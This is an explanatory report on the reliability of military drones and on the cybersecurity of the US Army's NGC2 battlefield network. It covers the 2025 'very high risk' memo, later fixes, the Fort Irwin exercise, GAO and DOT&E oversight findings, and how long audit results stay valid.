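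Nobody has published comparable totals for the drone boats. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, but their collision rate can't be calculated without their hours at sea. One collision in 500 hours of sailing would be alarming, while one in 500,000 might be better than human crews achieve. The Maritime Executive points out that people cause collisions regularly and that accidents involving uncrewed vessels attract extra attention.

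Manufacturers' figures have the opposite bias. Anduril describes the reported failures as a small part of thousands of tests a year, and says that 13 Army units flew the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year. It also says that one brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with the drone than units without it, but does not explain how effectiveness was measured. Reuters reported a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and how some of its drones performed in tests and combat. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would need a complete list of flights and failures and a consistent definition of failure.

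Successes can also escape notice because a drone that completes a routine patrol is not news, though unusual successes do get reported. In June 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) described a rescue by a Saronic boat that the Navy had sent to the region in March. The rescue shows that such a boat can do useful work outside a test, but a single rescue, like a single collision, is weak evidence of how reliable the boats are.

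Heavy press coverage can make a few failures look like many. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists about 30 articles, most of which seem to repeat the same two original reports. The labelling software also classes the same drone crashes as an "incident" when one outlet reports them and as a "hazard" when another does. A count of entries or labels would therefore reflect press coverage and the labelling software as well as accidents.

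## Security audits of military networks

A security audit compares a system with the rules it should follow, to find missing safeguards before an accident exposes them. The most detailed public example for a networked force is an internal review of NGC2, the US Army's shared battlefield network.

*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes NGC2 as having four layers. Soldiers use the applications in the top layer. A data layer supplies all the applications with information, an infrastructure layer provides computing and storage, and a transport layer of radios and satellite links moves the data.

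### The memo of September 2025

In 2025, Anduril won a $100 million contract to build an NGC2 prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. It said it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that said the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported these findings from the memo:

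- Any authorised user could reach every application and all data, whatever the user's clearance or duties.
- The system did not log what users did.
- It hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli based the rating on the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

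The flaw counts are the least informative part of the memo. Automated scanners often flag the same mistake several times, or flag code that no attacker can reach, so 200 unassessed warnings may be less serious than one confirmed flaw. The findings on access and logging are more reliable, because a reviewer can confirm them by logging in as an ordinary user and opening a file that user has no reason to see.

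### Why a shared network makes these flaws worse

Open access exposes more data on a shared network than on a single radar, because the network holds everything that every unit has contributed. A unit that guards its own accounts perfectly can still lose its data through another unit's account. Suppose 1,000 soldiers use a network with 40 applications, each soldier needs five of them, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen during an operation. The chance that an enemy steals at least one account is then about 63 per cent. A stolen account would have opened all 40 applications in the prototype, but it opens only five if access depends on a soldier's role.

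Missing logs matter more when many companies handle the same message. Suppose a report of a truck's position passes through a drone, a mapping application, a planning tool and the command software, each from a different firm, and reaches the artillery with an error of 400 metres. A log would show where the position changed. Without one, all four firms can truthfully say that their products pass their own tests, and the force may have to disconnect all four products to be safe. Logs also help a force notice a compromised member.

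Each unassessed application added to a network raises the chance that an intruder can get in. If each application has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets an intruder in, and the flaws are independent, a network that runs 40 applications has an 87 per cent chance of being open to attack. Choosing excellent suppliers for 39 of them does not help much if an intruder can enter through the fortieth and reach the rest of the network.

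The flaws are also more serious in combination. A flawed application could let an intruder take over a user's session, open access would let the intruder read everything, and the lack of logs would hide the theft. For authorised users, the prototype lacked both the policy check and the record-keeping of the zero-trust example described earlier.

### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement and the memo can both be true, because the flaw counts concerned other companies' applications, and missing access rules can be a fault in how engineers integrated the system.

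Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and reducing them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. On 3 October, four weeks after the memo, he told Reuters that engineers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported a stronger claim from Army officials, that they had fixed the problems immediately.

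Garciga's estimate is plausible for flaws in code, which a programmer can often correct in an afternoon. Limiting access by role usually takes longer, because somebody has to decide what a medic, a drone operator and an allied liaison officer may each see in every application. It is unclear from the published replies when the prototype began to limit access by role or to log users' actions.

Anduril also cited a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which soldiers using its software fired 26 howitzer missions, and it contrasted their speed with the delays of a crew using older equipment. Faster fire is a benefit and the main reason the Army wants the network. But an exercise like this does not test the concern raised in the memo, because a network that an enemy has secretly entered may work just as fast.

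The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the current version of Congress's annual defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report on the programme.

### One data layer for every division

Until June 2026, the Army was testing two designs, one led by Anduril with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the other by Lockheed Martin with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. On 22 June, the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)). Lockheed still leads the overall system at the 25th, but that system will also be built on Anduril's Lattice software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

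A common layer makes the memo's problems easier to fix, because the Army can set access rules and keep logs in one place. But one flaw in that layer could affect every division. The drone boats that idled together in May 2025 also relied on Lattice. A second data layer would have given the Army some protection against a shared flaw, but every message between the two would have needed translation, which creates errors of its own.

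The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that even five years was too slow for the divisions and that he wanted to finish in two or three, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

### The Fort Irwin exercise

In July 2026, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, California. The Army invited a few reporters, and Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes what they learned. The network now combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining, and security teams kept scanning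 while soldiers used it.

During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is a clear improvement on a network without user logs. Axios does not report what the investigators found, so the tools may have caught an intruder or raised a false alarm.

False alarms are a serious problem in a network this size. If the tools check 40 applications once an hour, they make 960 checks a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would shut down about one healthy application daily. An enemy who learned what triggers a quarantine could also provoke one, perhaps to disable the artillery's software just before an attack. Soldiers therefore need another way to do the work of any application the network might isolate. Some soldiers at Fort Irwin had one by accident,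 because they were still learning to use their tablets and had kept their whiteboard maps.

Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems. Lost connections weaken security as well as command, since a disconnected tablet cannot receive a software fix or an order to block an application. The desert heat also caused hardware problems, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026).

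Commanders had already made the vendors redesign the tablet software's login, which had required soldiers to enter long, complex passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers now log in once, and other security controls run in the background. This removes a strong reason to share accounts but makes a captured tablet more useful to an enemy. If a login lasts 12 hours and an enemy takes the tablet after four, the enemy has eight hours of access unless somebody reports the loss or a background control detects the new user.

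### Did security shape the platform from the beginning?

Army leaders told reporters at Fort Irwin that cybersecurity had shaped NGC2 from the beginning and had determined which vendors could take part. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 memo, because the prototype hosted applications that the Army had never assessed.

Security review seems to have started early, although some basic security features arrived late. The Army's reviewer examined the prototype within months of the contract, before a whole division depended on it. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, argued that taking a finished system apart to scan it would "take forever". He is probably right, and the reviewer's early memo is an example of the practice he recommends.

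| Finding in September 2025 | What officials described in July 2026 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised user could reach everything | A single login with layered controls behind it | Whether each user can reach only what the job requires |
| No log of users' activity | Tools that monitor applications for unusual behaviour | Whether the network also records what people do, and who reads the records |
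| Applications that the Army had not assessed | Scans and reviews of every application | How many vendors failed, and how many known flaws the Army accepted |

Nearly everything in the middle column comes from officials responsible for the programme, so an independent audit would be valuable. GAO's August 2026 audit examined NGC2's cost and schedule, not its security, but it cites Army testers' evaluation of an exercise in January and February. The testers found the communication links resilient, though the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. They left two assessments to later events: a review of the system's vulnerabilities and a profile of how well it would survive new threats.

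The 4th Infantry Division's exercise in May included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. But the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), which announced in July that NGC2 was "ready to scale", gives no results from the attacks or the assessment. It quotes Ellis calling the network "functional but not optimized".

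The Army has continued to expand the network since then. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported in September that the corps was the first unit to replace an older network with the new one under a consolidated process. In October, the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for more applications (Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, has acknowledged that later units may get less preparation time than the two test divisions had. That would give them less opportunity to find problems before they depend on the network.

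### Weapon programmes and the office that tests them

NGC2's early weaknesses were not unusual. In 2018, GAO reported that the Pentagon's own tests routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development (Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018)). The tests did not cover every programme or the full range of threats, according to HSToday's *GAO*, so the true number of vulnerabilities was probably higher. The report also described a programme that had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

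GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) shows limited progress. Fewer major programmes completed their main cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones than a year earlier. Among fast-track programmes, which are meant to take no more than five years, four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments on time, compared with three of 12 the year before. The fall from 25 to 21 per cent means little, because one more on-time programme would have reversed it. It is more important that about four in five did not plan to follow the guidance.

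Late tests are a problem because flaws cost more to fix once production has started. The US Air Force's programmes to fit its B-52 bombers with new engines and a new radar have both scheduled two important cybersecurity tests for after production starts. The guidance in force during GAO's review recommended doing those tests during development.

More programmes reported using zero-trust principles than in 2025, but most still had no zero-trust strategy. One reason programme offices gave was that their weapon had no network connection. That reason is sensible only until the weapon is connected to a network, as the 1990s radar in the earlier example was.

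These figures have two limits as evidence about drone forces. GAO got much of its information from questionnaires sent to programme offices, and it counted whether assessments happened on time, not how many attacks the weapons withstood. It also selected 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which include some uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Many cheap drones fall below the cost threshold, even though an enemy can use one to get into an expensive network.

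Independent testing has meanwhile become harder. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. Even so, there are nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

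Staff at the testing office told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). They reported gaps in expertise in several areas, including electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO did not identify a weapon that had already reached troops with such faults. The effect on cybersecurity is also uncertain, because the office created a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other units.

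### Networks that join the services

NGC2 belongs to one service, but the Pentagon also wants to connect sensors and weapons across all the services, an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that six years into that work, GAO found piecemeal progress and services working largely in isolation. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, a way to share lessons, and action on the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two of the recommendations and partly agreed with the third.

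Security also suffers when the services work in isolation. If the Army approves an application after its own scans and the Navy's network then accepts data from it, the Navy is relying on tests it did not set. Contracts can make this worse if they omit cybersecurity requirements, acceptance criteria and checks, because a supplier can then meet the contract and still deliver an insecure product. GAO has recommended that the Navy tell its programmes how to write these into contracts.

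Testing a whole joint network is harder than testing its parts. The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture links the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations. DOT&E had too little data to judge how well the architecture would keep working under cyberattack, or even to make a preliminary assessment of its effectiveness. As in its two previous annual reports, the office advised the command to settle requirements for the whole architecture. Until the command does, testers face the lack of firm requirements that Honour described.

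All of these findings are American, but forces in other countries that publish no audits may have the same gaps.

### How long an audit result lasts

An audit can prove that a safeguard is missing with a single counterexample. If a cook can open the artillery's target list, the access rules do not work. Finding the safeguard in place proves much less. Even if the network refuses a cook who asks in the ordinary way, an intelligence service might steal an officer's account, bribe an administrator or use a flaw that nobody else knows about. Chiulli's rating was a judgement about likelihood rather than the result of an attack, so a capable enemy might have found the prototype even easier to enter than the memo suggests, or might have failed to reach it at all.

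Later software updates can also undo fixes or introduce new flaws. If 40 applications each receive an update every two weeks, the network changes 1,040 times a year. If scanning misses a serious new flaw in one update out of 200, about five such flaws will get through each year. Garciga said in October 2025 that the Palantir cloud service on which NGC2 relies might soon receive a "continuous authority to operate", which lets a supplier release updates faster. Both repairs and new flaws can then reach the network sooner. Under this kind of authority, the Army approves the supplier's process for producing new versions of the software instead of a particular version.

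GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, describes AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with stolen credentials because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check. AI is therefore making the basic gaps that audits find well easier to exploit. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code, but a 2025 audit that judged a flaw too difficult to exploit may already be out of date.

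A force can keep some audit results current by repeating the checks automatically. After every update, one program could use a test account with a cook's permissions to try to open the target list, and a second could confirm that the network blocked and logged the attempt. This would take seconds and would detect whether two of the memo's three problems had returned. It would not detect new flaws in applications, so the Army would still need to run scans and have people try to break in.
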